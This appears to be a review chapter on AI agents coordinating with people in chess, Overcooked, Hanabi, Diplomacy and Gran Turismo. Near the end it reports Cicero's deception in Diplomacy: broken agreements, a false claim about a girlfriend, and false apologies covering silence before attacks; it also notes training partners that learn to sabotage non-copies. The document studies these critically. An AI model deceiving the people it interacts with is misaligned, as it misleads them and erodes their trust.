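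The team first simulated one piece of advice in each of 500,000 positions. Its method's advice beat Stockfish's by more than 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and by about 0.3 points for those rated 2400. The network that simulated the players also supplied the method's advice, which favours the method. In simulated full games, Stockfish's advice was better when given often enough, because an engine that chooses most of the moves can also play the follow-ups to them. The new method stayed ahead for 800-rated players even when the program chose half the moves, but for 2400-rated players it stayed ahead only when the program chose up to about 5% of them.

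Twenty club players played 600 games. Each game began just after a move made by the new method, by Stockfish or by the network's imitation of a human player, and the participant played on against the same network. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the new method's move than after the other two, and the lead over Stockfish exceeded 35 points in the lowest-rated group. The strongest players did equally well after the new method's move and Stockfish's.

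These gains are much larger than a player would see in ordinary games. Detecting a difference of one or two points would have taken tens of thousands of games, so Narayanan and colleagues used only positions where their model predicted a lead of at least 20 points. Even in those positions, the predicted lead did not appear among the strongest players. Unlike real users, participants could not reject the advice. The study measured results, not learning, so it does not show whether players improve faster with manageable advice than by studying the engine's best moves.

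### Teams of people and machines

In "freestyle" chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008, people could play with a computer's help. Teams of a person and a program, known as centaurs, consistently finished first, although programs alone were already superhuman. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) simulated such teams playing against Stockfish, with a 1900-rated Maia in the human role and a Leela network as the machine. When Maia and Leela suggested different moves, a "manager" program chose between them.

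With partners of similar strength, Maia alone scored 40% and Leela alone 35%. Using a strong version of Stockfish as manager raised the team's score to between 48% and 50%. Making this manager search further helped little, even though at its strongest it would have scored 94% playing its own moves. It evaluated each suggestion as if it would play the rest of the game itself, which is the same mistake as giving a club player the engine's move.

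A manager trained only on game results scored 54%. It saw the position but not the suggested moves, and learned which partner to trust in each position. The researchers could not reduce its choices to a simple rule. A weighted sum of familiar features, such as material and king safety, always picked the same partner. When Leela was much stronger than Maia, neither kind of manager beat Leela alone. An "oracle" that could simulate the opponent's replies still did, which suggests that the weaker partner had a few valuable moves but that they were hard to identify.

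These conclusions carry over to people only if Maia is a fair substitute for them, and playing in a team could lead it into positions that were rare in its training games. Shoresh and Loewenstein therefore examined 10,000 disagreements between Maia and Leela for known human biases. As expected, Maia chose more captures, checks and castling moves than Leela, and fewer moves on the edges of the board. But it moved pieces backwards no less often than Leela, although people tend to overlook such moves. Maia thus differs from Leela mostly in a human direction, but the study included no human players and doesn't show that Maia has these biases as strongly as people do.

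### Copying human mistakes

A model trained to predict ordinary players will also learn their errors. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens in Maia-2. The researchers collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every setting. Retraining only the last layer, which converts the network's activity into a move, raised Maia-2's accuracy on new positions of this kind from 14% to 83% at settings below 1200.

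The network therefore still contained the information needed for a better move when it blundered. A real beginner may blunder because they never learned the relevant idea, so Maia-2 can predict a beginner's move without reproducing the reason for it. A tutoring program that treated the network's internal knowledge as the pupil's would overestimate what the pupil knows.

The objection matters most if the model itself plays or teaches, since a student could pick up its bad habits. In the advice study and in Hamade and colleagues' expector, the human model only predicts what a person will do, and the program uses the prediction to choose something better. The model needs to include human errors for this purpose, because otherwise it would assume perfect follow-up, as Stockfish does. In other games, some researchers instead use such a model to keep a stronger agent's play close to human play.

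A more serious limitation is that these models describe the average player at a given rating. In Hamade and colleagues' tag-team games, an expector partnered with imitations of 23 individual players scored a median of 53.3% when it used the nearest general version of Maia to model its partner, compared with 66.5% when its model of the partner was exact. According to Carlson, earlier personal models needed at least 5,000 games from each player. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports that a model can improve its accuracy by about 1.9 percentage points with 20 games from a new player, by starting from what it has learned about similar players.

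## Cooperative games where self-trained agents fail with human partners

Hamade and colleagues built their chess partners around Maia, a model of how weaker players move. Most agents for cooperative games have trained only with copies of themselves, without such a model. They can score very highly this way and then do badly with a person who plays sensibly but differently. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in the kitchen game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi.

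### Two cooks in one kitchen

In the research version of Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues built in 2019, two cooks share a small grid of floor squares and counters. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. This version has five kitchens that pose different problems. In Coordination Ring, the floor is a narrow loop, so cooks walking in opposite directions block each other. In Counter Circuit, the floor runs around a long counter, and cooks can walk less by passing onions across it.

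Copies of the same agent handle these problems well. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), self-play agents averaged 158 points in Counter Circuit, or about eight soups, when paired with copies of themselves. They averaged 32 points, fewer than two soups, when paired with a self-play agent from a different training run.

Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents failed with human partners. One had learned to use only the top pot of two, so it stood waiting for soup from that pot while its partner filled the other. In Coordination Ring, agents acted as if everyone would move around the ring in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

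The remedy was to train an agent with a model of human play. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained two imitation models on separate halves of the data. One model became the new agent's training partner, and the other stood in for an unfamiliar person in tests. The agent first played with a copy of itself, which the human model gradually replaced. Unlike a human anchor, this model serves only as a partner, so the agent can play quite differently from it.

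With a simulated human partner, the agent trained with a human model did much better than the self-play agents. Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of three kinds of agent, trained by plain self-play, by self-play within a population of agents, or with the human model. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about level with the best in the other two, a significant advantage overall. The gain was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents, which a fixed model of a person can't do. The human model was also poor in Counter Circuit, and the agent trained with it did less well there.

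### A private code in Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of a limited supply of tokens to give a hint, telling another player which of their cards have a particular colour or number. The team loses a life when someone plays a card out of order, and the third such mistake ends the game. Hints are scarce, so players infer more from them than their literal meaning. People usually assume that a hint points to the card that matters.

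Carroll and colleagues describe Hanabi agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card is playable. Suppose no stack has been started, and the partner holds a red 4 and has just drawn a white 1. The agent hints "red". If the partner is a copy of the agent, it plays the white 1 and the team scores. A human partner guesses that the red card must be the red 1 and plays it, so the team loses a life.

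Such a code can begin by chance, like the self-play driver's lean to the left. If an agent happens to hint "red" slightly more often when the newest card is playable, training strengthens the habit until it becomes a rule.

Other-play, a method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, is meant to stop agents from developing arbitrary codes during self-play. It randomly relabels the game for one of the two partners during training, using only changes that leave the rules intact. The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, for example, so one player's red can be the other's blue. A code in which "red" has a special meaning then stops working, and training favours hints that work whatever the colours are called.

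The effect appears in a simple game where two strangers each press one of ten buttons and score only if they choose the same one. Nine identical buttons are worth 1 point, and a tenth that looks different is worth 0.9. A self-play agent settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with its copy, but two agents from separate runs match only one time in nine, averaging about 0.11. If training shuffles the nine identical buttons, the agent can't rely on any of them and learns to press the different one, which scores 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

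The drawback is that designers must know in advance which parts of a game are interchangeable. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OvercookedV2* that in Overcooked these parts differ from kitchen to kitchen.

### Training with varied partners

Another remedy is to train an agent with many different partners. Fictitious co-play (FCP), from 2021, starts by training several self-play agents in separate runs and saving a copy of each at an early, a middle and a late stage. A new agent then trains with these copies, which no longer learn. The early copies act as unskilled partners. Because no single habit works with every copy, the new agent has to respond to what its partner does.

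But these partners all trained for the same goal, and people may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that accepts both onion and tomato soups. A person who dislikes onions fetches only tomatoes, but the FCP agent keeps adding onions, and the mixed soup is worthless. The paper proposes HSP, which gives the training partners their own preferences.

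Researchers can also train partners with clashing habits by rewarding each one for scoring well with its copy and badly with the others. However, a partner can learn a signal for recognising its copy and sabotage the game with anyone who doesn't return it. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduces CoMeDi, a method that adds a form of training to discourage this. In a test with 25 people in Coordination Ring, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents that scored higher with them than an expert human partner did, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.045).

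Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, prevent sabotage in a different way. They first train a model to generate partners that resemble a set of cooperative agents, then freeze it. A second program searches the model's range for partners that the agent handles badly. It looks for the highest value of

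regret = partner's score with its own copy − partner's score with the agent

A partner that scores 200 with its copy and 80 with the agent has a regret of 120, the difference between the two scores. A partner that stands in a corner scores 0 with everyone, so its regret is 0 and the search does not select it. When Chaudhary and colleagues searched only for the lowest team score, they got partners that stood in a corner.

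Forty people each played six rounds, one with this agent and one with each of five rivals. In Counter Circuit, the new agent did about as well as the best earlier method, GAMMA, which draws partners from the same kind of generator but without the search. In a harder kitchen with two kinds of soup, it scored 38% higher. The reported p-values, one as small as 10⁻¹⁸¹, are too small to be credible for 40 people playing six rounds each. The analysis seems to have treated related measurements as independent, so the 38% may be less certain than it looks.

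The state-blocking method of Kang and colleagues creates variety by penalising the training partners for particular situations. A partner's reward becomes

reward = points from the game − α × (closeness to the blocked situation)

where α sets the size of the penalty. A partner that loses points near one spot on its usual route finds another route, and a different blocked situation produces a different habit. The main agent trains about half the time with its own copies and half with these partners, and it isn't told which situation is blocked.

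Blocking something essential, such as picking up a plate, would produce a useless partner. The method therefore estimates how much each block lowers the expected score and chooses the more damaging blocks less often. By the end of training, it chooses a block that lowers the expected score by 2 units e⁻² times (about one seventh) as often as one that doesn't lower it.

The table gives average scores in Counter Circuit. The last column pairs agents from different runs of the same method.

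| Training method | With own copy | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 | 32 |
| FCP | 103 | 107 |
| GAMMA | 66 | 74 |
| Self-play in varied kitchens | 82 | 52 |
| State blocking | 246 | 168 |

FCP closes the gap between scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners, but it lowers the score with familiar ones. State blocking raises both scores. When Kang and colleagues removed the penalised partners from state blocking's training, its score with agents from other training runs fell from 168 to 38, so those partners account for most of the gain.

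In Kang and colleagues' human study, 40 people each played 35 one-minute games with seven kinds of agent in five kitchens, without knowing which agent they had. State blocking gave the highest average score in every kitchen and the fewest collisions per soup. People also agreed most strongly that they and this partner had "coordinated well as a team". However, Kang and colleagues tuned state blocking's two main settings for each kitchen, while the rival methods apparently kept the same settings throughout.

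### Training in varied kitchens

A habit such as "always use the top pot" fails once the pots move. In 2025 Jha and colleagues trained an agent in a large number of computer-generated kitchens and found that it also cooperated better with unfamiliar people, although its only training partner was itself.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that agents trained in varied surroundings can still develop private conventions. In one of their games, there are two goals, and two agents score by stopping at the same one. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions coped with new positions, but their scores dropped when the partner was also new.

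One method varies both the kitchens and the partners during training. It first trains several self-play agents across generated kitchens, then trains another agent across generated kitchens with saved versions of the first agents as partners. With new goal positions and a new partner, this agent scored about twice as much as the self-play agent. It also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like a moment later, which requires anticipating the partner's next action. Without this prediction task, scores with unfamiliar AI partners were clearly lower.

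In the human study, 73 people each played one short game with each of six agents in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five in both kitchens, even though it had never trained in them and four of the others had trained only there. People rated it as better at adapting to them, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. Because each person played only one game with each agent, the study does not show how well a team improves with practice. It also did not include state blocking, so it is unknown which of the two methods works better with people.

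Zhang and colleagues also found that an AI partner could be identified as an early, middle or late version with a probe of the network's activity, and the probe's accuracy rose as the game went on. With human partners, the probe's estimate loosely tracked how much Overcooked experience they reported. The agent also behaved differently depending on its partner's skill. For example, when the nearest pot held one onion and another held two, the agent usually used the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, relying on the partner to add the last onion. With a weak partner it tended to fill the other pot, which guaranteed at least one soup.

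### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions

An agent can fail with an unfamiliar partner because the two follow different conventions, or because the partner creates a situation the agent has never seen. Gessler and colleagues argue that the second cause explains most failures in Overcooked. They illustrate it with a toy game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each press lights a numbered bulb, and Bob can always tell which animal it was from whether the number is odd or even, so the players don't need to agree on a convention. Self-play pairs still fail when the researchers swap partners between them, because each Bob has learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice lights.

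When Gessler and colleagues played Overcooked with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, putting plates on several counters was enough to disrupt the agents' play. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion. Atari agents fail in a similar way when a small edit to the game creates situations they did not encounter in training.

To test the idea, they trained ten agents by self-play and regularly paired them with one another, saving every tenth situation that arose. The agents then continued self-play from these saved situations. Different agents never trained together, so they could not develop shared conventions. The table gives average scores before and after this change.

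| Kitchen | Own copy, ordinary training | Other runs, ordinary training | Own copy, wider training | Other runs, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

Gessler and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the original game is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. Unfamiliar situations explain nearly all of the gap in Forced Coordination, where one cook must hand everything to the other, but a gap of 71 points remains in Coordination Ring. Conventions seem to matter there. Zhang and colleagues found that self-play agents from some training runs set off clockwise when holding an onion in the bottom left corner, while those from other runs set off anticlockwise.

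Carroll and colleagues considered whether their human model helped only by leading the agent into more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, but in light of the criticism, the added variety looks like a substantial part of the explanation. For the same reason, a high score with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked is weak evidence that a method can cope with clashing conventions.

OvercookedV2, which Gessler and colleagues built to replace the original game, makes conventions matter. Cooks see only nearby squares, the recipe changes, and often only one cook can see what it is. Self-play agents invent signals that a stranger wouldn't understand, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. In one simple kitchen they averaged 154 points with their copies and −55 with agents from other training runs, because wrong soups lose points. Training from a wider range of situations raised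 the score with other runs only to −17. Other-play reached 4 and FCP 46, though FCP scored only 64 with its own copy. The cooks in this kitchen could have pressed a button that reveals the recipe for a small points penalty, and a stranger would have understood that signal. The human studies of 2025 and 2026 described here all used versions of the original game, so they don't test how well the newer methods would handle hidden information with people.

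### Good scores without much cooperation

A person can make up for a poor partner, since one cook can make soup alone in most kitchens. A team may therefore score well while the agent ignores everything its partner does. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measured cooperation directly by counting useful exchanges, in which one player's action makes the other's possible and the object ends up in a served soup. For example, a person might put an onion on the counter, which the agent then cooks into a soup that is served.

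They tested four agents, all of which had trained with varied partners. Two were FCP and HSP, and the others were MEP, which rewards a population of partners for acting in varied ways, and a further population method called COLE. They recruited 36 people, of whom 31 took part in the final study. These are the average results in Counter Circuit:

| Agent | Score with own copy | Exchanges with own copy | Score with people | Exchanges with people | People's offers left unanswered |
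|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 10.2 | 76 | 1.9 | 70% |
| MEP | 100 | 1.1 | 50 | 0.9 | 82% |
| HSP | 120 | 1.8 | 41 | 1.4 | 81% |
| FCP | 60 | 0 | 23 | 1.0 | 98% |

COLE and HSP scored the same when paired with copies of themselves, but the COLE pair made more than five times as many exchanges. When the agents played with people, the score in Counter Circuit was only weakly correlated with the number of exchanges (0.19). In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone, the correlation was 0.81, and the agents left 37 to 41% of offers unanswered.

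The measure counts any onion on a counter as an offer, but a person may have put it there for some other reason. Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test by pairing the agents with a scripted cook whose whole strategy was to pass onions across the counter. HSP and FCP never used any of these onions and scored 0. MEP ignored 76% of the offers and COLE ignored 89%.

Team score is therefore a fair measure of cooperation only in kitchens that force cooks to cooperate. In other kitchens, researchers also need to count something else, such as exchanges or the collisions that Kang and colleagues recorded. Biswas and colleagues also trained three of the methods with a bonus for useful exchanges. Exchanges rose steadily and scores stayed about the same, but the researchers have not yet tested the resulting agents with people.

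### What people prefer in a partner

Team score can also fail to predict which partner people prefer. In 2021 Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had people play Hanabi with two agents without telling them which was which. One followed hand-written rules, and the other had learned by other-play. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, yet people clearly preferred the rule-based agent and rated it better on nearly every question, including trust and how well they understood it. Other-play removes codes that depend on arbitrary labels, but people may still not recognise the strategy that remains.

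In Overcooked, people's preferences have followed scores more closely than in Hanabi. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained an agent whose rewards for delivering soups, filling pots and plating varied at random from game to game, so that its copies behaved like a varied set of partners. In an experiment with 59 people, this agent scored higher than a self-play agent in four of the five kitchens, and most people preferred it in the same four. An Overcooked player can see the whole kitchen and what the partner is doing, whereas a Hanabi player has to trust the partner's hints. This may explain why an opaque partner annoyed people more in Hanabi.

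A second experiment tested whether 116 people wanted to control the agent. In some rounds they could encourage it to deliver soups or fill pots, or discourage it from doing so. In others they could see the settings but not change them, or the settings were hidden. Afterwards they rated the agent on a 21-point scale. The table shows how much each condition raised the ratings compared with hidden settings, after adjusting for the team's score and the settings themselves.

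| Rating | Settings visible but fixed | Settings chosen by the person | One extra soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | +1.8 | +2.1 | +0.9 |
| Effective | +0.4 (not significant) | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| Enjoyable | +0.2 (not significant) | +1.4 | +1.2 |

Seeing the settings made the agent feel almost as much more predictable as choosing them did. Only choosing them made the agent more enjoyable, and the effect was slightly larger than that of an extra soup. In three of the five kitchens, people tended to choose settings that encouraged one job and discouraged the other, which gave the agent a clear role, even though other settings scored as well or better.

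## Diplomacy agents trained to stay close to human play

The partners in Overcooked and Hanabi share a score, so neither gains by misleading the other. In the board game Diplomacy, players need allies to gain ground, but only one player can win outright. An agent trained by self-play beat top players in a two-player version of the game but did poorly in the full version. Researchers at Meta then trained agents with a penalty for departing from human play, and these did much better with people.

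### Alliances that nobody can enforce

In Diplomacy, seven players each control one European power. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of them with a supply centre, and a player who holds 18 centres wins. Each turn, players write an order for each of their units, and everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, help carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. Units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails without support.

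Players negotiate in private before writing their orders, and their promises are not binding. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they signal through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit that needs no help.

If nobody reaches 18 centres, researchers usually divide the win by this formula:

score = (player's centres)² / (sum of the squares of all players' centres)

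Three surviving players with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The average score across seven players is one seventh, or 14.3%.

Diplomacy is zero-sum because the players' scores add up to 100%, but the guarantee for self-play covers only two-player games. With seven players, two opponents can combine against a player whose strategy is sound. Allies also need conventions, for example about who attacks a province and who supports the attack.

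### An agent that learned without human games

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play from a random initialisation. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders on a turn, too many to examine, so one network proposes promising sets and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposals and tries small changes to the best ones to find orders that the first network missed.

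In a two-player version, France against Austria, top players could practise against DORA before the official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side, for an overall score of 87%. A correction for luck lowers this to 78%, which is still clearly superhuman. But a program trained only to beat a frozen copy of DORA won about 90% of its games against that copy, much as the ring attacker did against KataGo.

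In the seven-player game, the team placed one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot is an older agent that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. The "human-start" agent uses DORA's training method, but it begins with networks trained on human games and takes its proposals from the original human-trained network throughout training.

| Single agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-start agents |
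|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-start | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA scored less than an even share among SearchBots, but SearchBot did far worse among DORAs. It scored only 1.1% against six copies, so DORA was not simply the weaker player. Two DORA agents from separate training runs also scored only 3.2% and 7.5% among copies of each other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each run settles on its own equilibrium, which the play of outside agents does not fit. Unfamiliar positions could also explain part of the gap, as Gessler and colleagues found in Overcooked, and these pairings do not separate the two causes.

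### Choosing moves with a human anchor

Human data evidently helps, but an agent that only starts from it can drift away as self-play continues. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, keep the human policy in the calculation on every turn:

1. They train a policy to predict the orders that people gave in recorded games. This is the anchor.
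2. On each turn, the program takes up to 30 of the likeliest sets of orders for each player from the anchor.
3. It estimates the expected score of each set, given what the other players will probably do.
4. It looks for the policy with the highest value of

   expected score − λ × distance from the anchor

5. It predicts the other players with the same formula. Each prediction changes the expected scores of everyone else's orders, so the program repeats the calculation many times and averages the results.

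The weight λ sets how much a departure from human play costs. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each action, the program multiplies the policy's probability by the natural logarithm of (policy's probability / anchor's probability), then adds up the results. The distance is 0 when the two policies are identical and large when the agent relies on moves that people almost never make. For given expected scores, the best policy makes each action's probability proportional to

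anchor's probability × e^(expected score / λ)

Suppose a player has three options. People defend the border 70% of the time, attack a weak neighbour 29% of the time, and abandon the border to expand elsewhere 1% of the time. The table shows how often the agent would choose each option at high, middle and low weights.

| Option | People choose it | Expected score | λ = 1 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
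| Defend | 70% | 0.20 | 69% | 23% | 0% |
| Attack | 29% | 0.26 | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| Abandon | 1% | 0.28 | 1% | 5% | 96% |

At the middle weight, attacking is worth 0.06 more than defending, which multiplies its relative probability by e^(0.06/0.03), or about 7.4. The factor for abandoning the border is e^(0.08/0.03), or about 14.4. The three products are 0.70, 0.29 × 7.4 = 2.14 and 0.01 × 14.4 = 0.14. Dividing each by their total of 2.99 gives 23% for defending, 72% for attacking and 5% for abandoning the border.

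This policy has an expected score of 0.247 and a distance of 0.47 from the anchor, so its value after the penalty is 0.247 − 0.03 × 0.47 = 0.233. The value is 0.218 for copying people exactly and 0.28 − 0.03 × 4.6 = 0.142 for always abandoning the border.

The low penalty weight looks best if the expected scores are right. But the expected score of 0.28 depends on how other players respond to a move they rarely see, and a human ally might take that move as a betrayal. The estimates are likely to be least reliable for the moves the penalty discourages most.

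In tests by Jacob and colleagues, an agent with a penalty weight of 0.1 for straying from the human anchor predicted human orders about as accurately as the anchor alone and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of it. With a weight of 0.001, the agent scored about 5% more than the same kind of search without an anchor and predicted human orders better. In chess, adding search had previously made Maia less accurate at predicting human moves. When the team kept the search closer to Maia's own predictions, accuracy for players rated 1900 rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. Cornelisse and colleagues have since used a human anchor for simulated cars.

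### Diplodocus in a tournament with people

Diplodocus combines the anchor with self-play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave it a range of weights on the anchor instead of one, because some people follow habit more than others. Diplodocus predicts the other players' orders with weights from 0.0001 to 0.1, which keeps the predictions human-like, but it chooses its own orders with the lowest weight, which leaves them nearly unrestricted. On the first turn it uses higher weights to make its openings more like human ones.

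The team tested two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, which trained with different ranges of weights. They played in a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 human participants, with one agent and six people in each game. The players knew that an agent was present but not which power it controlled. DORA also took part, as did BRBot, an agent trained to play the best reply to a pure imitation of people. The table ranks the 39 people and four agents that played at least five games, using a rating that adjusts for opponents and starting power.

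| Player | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 1 |
| Best-rated person | 13 | 25% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 32 |

The standard error for each Diplodocus agent is 4 percentage points, too large to conclude from these results that either is better than the best people or BRBot. Bakhtin and colleagues claim only that Diplodocus plays at least at expert level. One person averaged 35%, but over only two games, and another scored 29% in a single game. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. Games between agents give a clearer ranking. Against a mixed group of programs, the two Diplodocus versions scored 29% and 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%.

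Three expert players then judged samples of the games without knowing which agent had played. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". The expert who praised it would least have liked to work with Diplodocus-High, which seemed self-interested. The same expert wrote that DORA did not seem to account for vindictiveness, since it kept playing as if a neighbour would not attack.

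Diplodocus played unconventionally even though it was trained to stay close to human play. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's later agent Cicero, describes how it played in an account collected by Dharna and colleagues. As Germany, traditionally a land power, it built a navy and left its border with France weak. Most French players did not attack, because a German navy did not threaten them. In another game, it won back Zijlstra's trust by supporting units that needed no support, then launched a crippling attack. Zijlstra has copied some of its ideas but still avoids the full German opening, which might raise the average score but could throw away a good game.

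### How Cicero ties its messages to its moves

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an agent that plays the full game, including the negotiations. The data came from webDiplomacy.net, where people had exchanged almost 13 million messages during games.

A language model trained only to imitate those messages would sound like a player, but nothing would connect its words to the agent's orders. The team therefore labelled each message with an intent, meaning the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation ended there. The labels came from another model, which had learned from conversations that appeared to be truthful. The language model then learned to write messages that fit a given intent. In a game, Cicero works as follows:

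1. It predicts every player's orders by anchored search. The anchor takes the conversation into account, so a promise of support makes support more likely in the prediction. If breaking the promise would benefit the other player, the search makes support less likely again.
2. It chooses its own orders for the turn by expected score, with a small penalty (λ = 0.003) for orders that would be unlikely after such a conversation.
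3. From the orders that the recipient might plausibly give, it picks those that are best for Cicero. Together with its own orders, these form the intent.
4. The language model writes candidate messages for that intent.
5. Filters remove nonsense, messages that contradict the intent, and messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, for example by warning the target of an attack.

Cicero updates the plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest version when the turn ends. Experts checked unfiltered messages from 126 game situations and found that 93% were consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when the model received the game state but no intent. In a separate test, the filter for contradictions caught 65% of the faulty messages.

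Cicero played 40 games with five-minute turns in an online league between August and October 2022. The organisers did not tell the other players that an agent was taking part. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game and second of the 19 who had played at least five. This is strong human-level play, but not superhuman play as defined here.

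### How much the messages mattered

Cicero played every league game with messages, so the league result does not show whether it won by talking well or by moving well. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, those three sent ordinary messages, messages restricted to game actions, or random messages from old human games. The best kind of message added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random ones, a difference that could be chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

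Copies of Cicero may have little need to talk because they already predict one another well, so the team also ran 24 games with people. Cicero won 20 of them. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally skilled. It also finished with more centres than people did as each of the seven powers, by between 0.2 centres as Italy and 6.9 as Austria.

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people for their planned orders before each negotiation and compared them with their final orders. People followed 10.9% of Cicero's suggestions that would have changed their plans, and 21.1% of such suggestions from other people. These players knew they faced bots and became good at spotting them, so distrust may explain some of the difference. The league's players had not been told they faced a bot. Together, the two studies are good evidence that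 Cicero's tactics were enough to win, but weaker evidence that its messages were useless with people who thought it was human.

Negotiation made more difference in a test of general language models. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 each played France in 20 games against six copies of a smaller model. On the study's game score, o3 led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by 0.65 with it, and the smaller lead could easily be chance. No people played, so the test does not show how either model would negotiate with them.

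### Broken promises and silence

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *AI Deception*, citing game transcripts. In one game, Cicero, as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then offered to defend England there. Since the agreement came first, a change of plan cannot explain the offer. In another game, when a player asked where Cicero had been during a ten-minute technical failure, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

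Such examples don't show how often Cicero behaves this way. Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program to count messages that committed the sender to a move the sender then did not make. These made up 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. The counts are rough, since about half of the program's detections were wrong and it missed broken alliances that involved no specific move. People nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages, twice the rate for messages from other people. By their own labels, people lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to each other.

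Zijlstra's account helps reconcile the low count with the complaints. Once Cicero planned to attack a player, it usually stopped writing to them. The language model produced honest messages about the attack, and the filter rejected them because they would have hurt Cicero's position. On the next turn, Cicero often apologised for not having seen the player's message in time. An intent covers only orders, so nothing required this excuse to be true, and it was false. Players often accepted it the first time and kept working with Cicero.

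Park and colleagues count a pattern of behaviour as deception if it regularly creates false beliefs to serve some other goal, whether or not the system has beliefs of its own. The excuses fit that definition, but a count of broken commitments about moves would include neither the excuses nor the silence.

Cicero's planning also leaves out much of the downside of a betrayal. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it considers how a message affects orders on the current turn, but not how it affects relations with the recipient later in the game.

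## Gran Turismo Sophy and the rules of fair racing

Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent from Sony AI, learned without human demonstrations, unlike the Diplomacy agents, which learned how people behave from recorded games. Its designers therefore had to write the conduct expected of a racing driver into its reward. In October 2021 it beat four of the world's best players of Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic racing game for the PlayStation 4. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain how they trained it in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*.

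### How Sophy learned to drive

Ten times a second, Sophy receives the car's speed, acceleration, tyre loads and tyre slip, along with the positions, speeds and accelerations of nearby cars. It also receives a map of roughly the next six seconds of track, made up of 60 points along each edge and 60 along the centre line. Its policy network returns two numbers, one for steering and one for throttle or brake.

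Sophy trained from scratch by reinforcement learning on 10 to 20 PlayStations, each running up to 20 of its cars at once. Within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the players in a reference set. It took at least nine more days, and more than 45,000 hours of driving in total, to cut the last few tenths of a second from its lap times.

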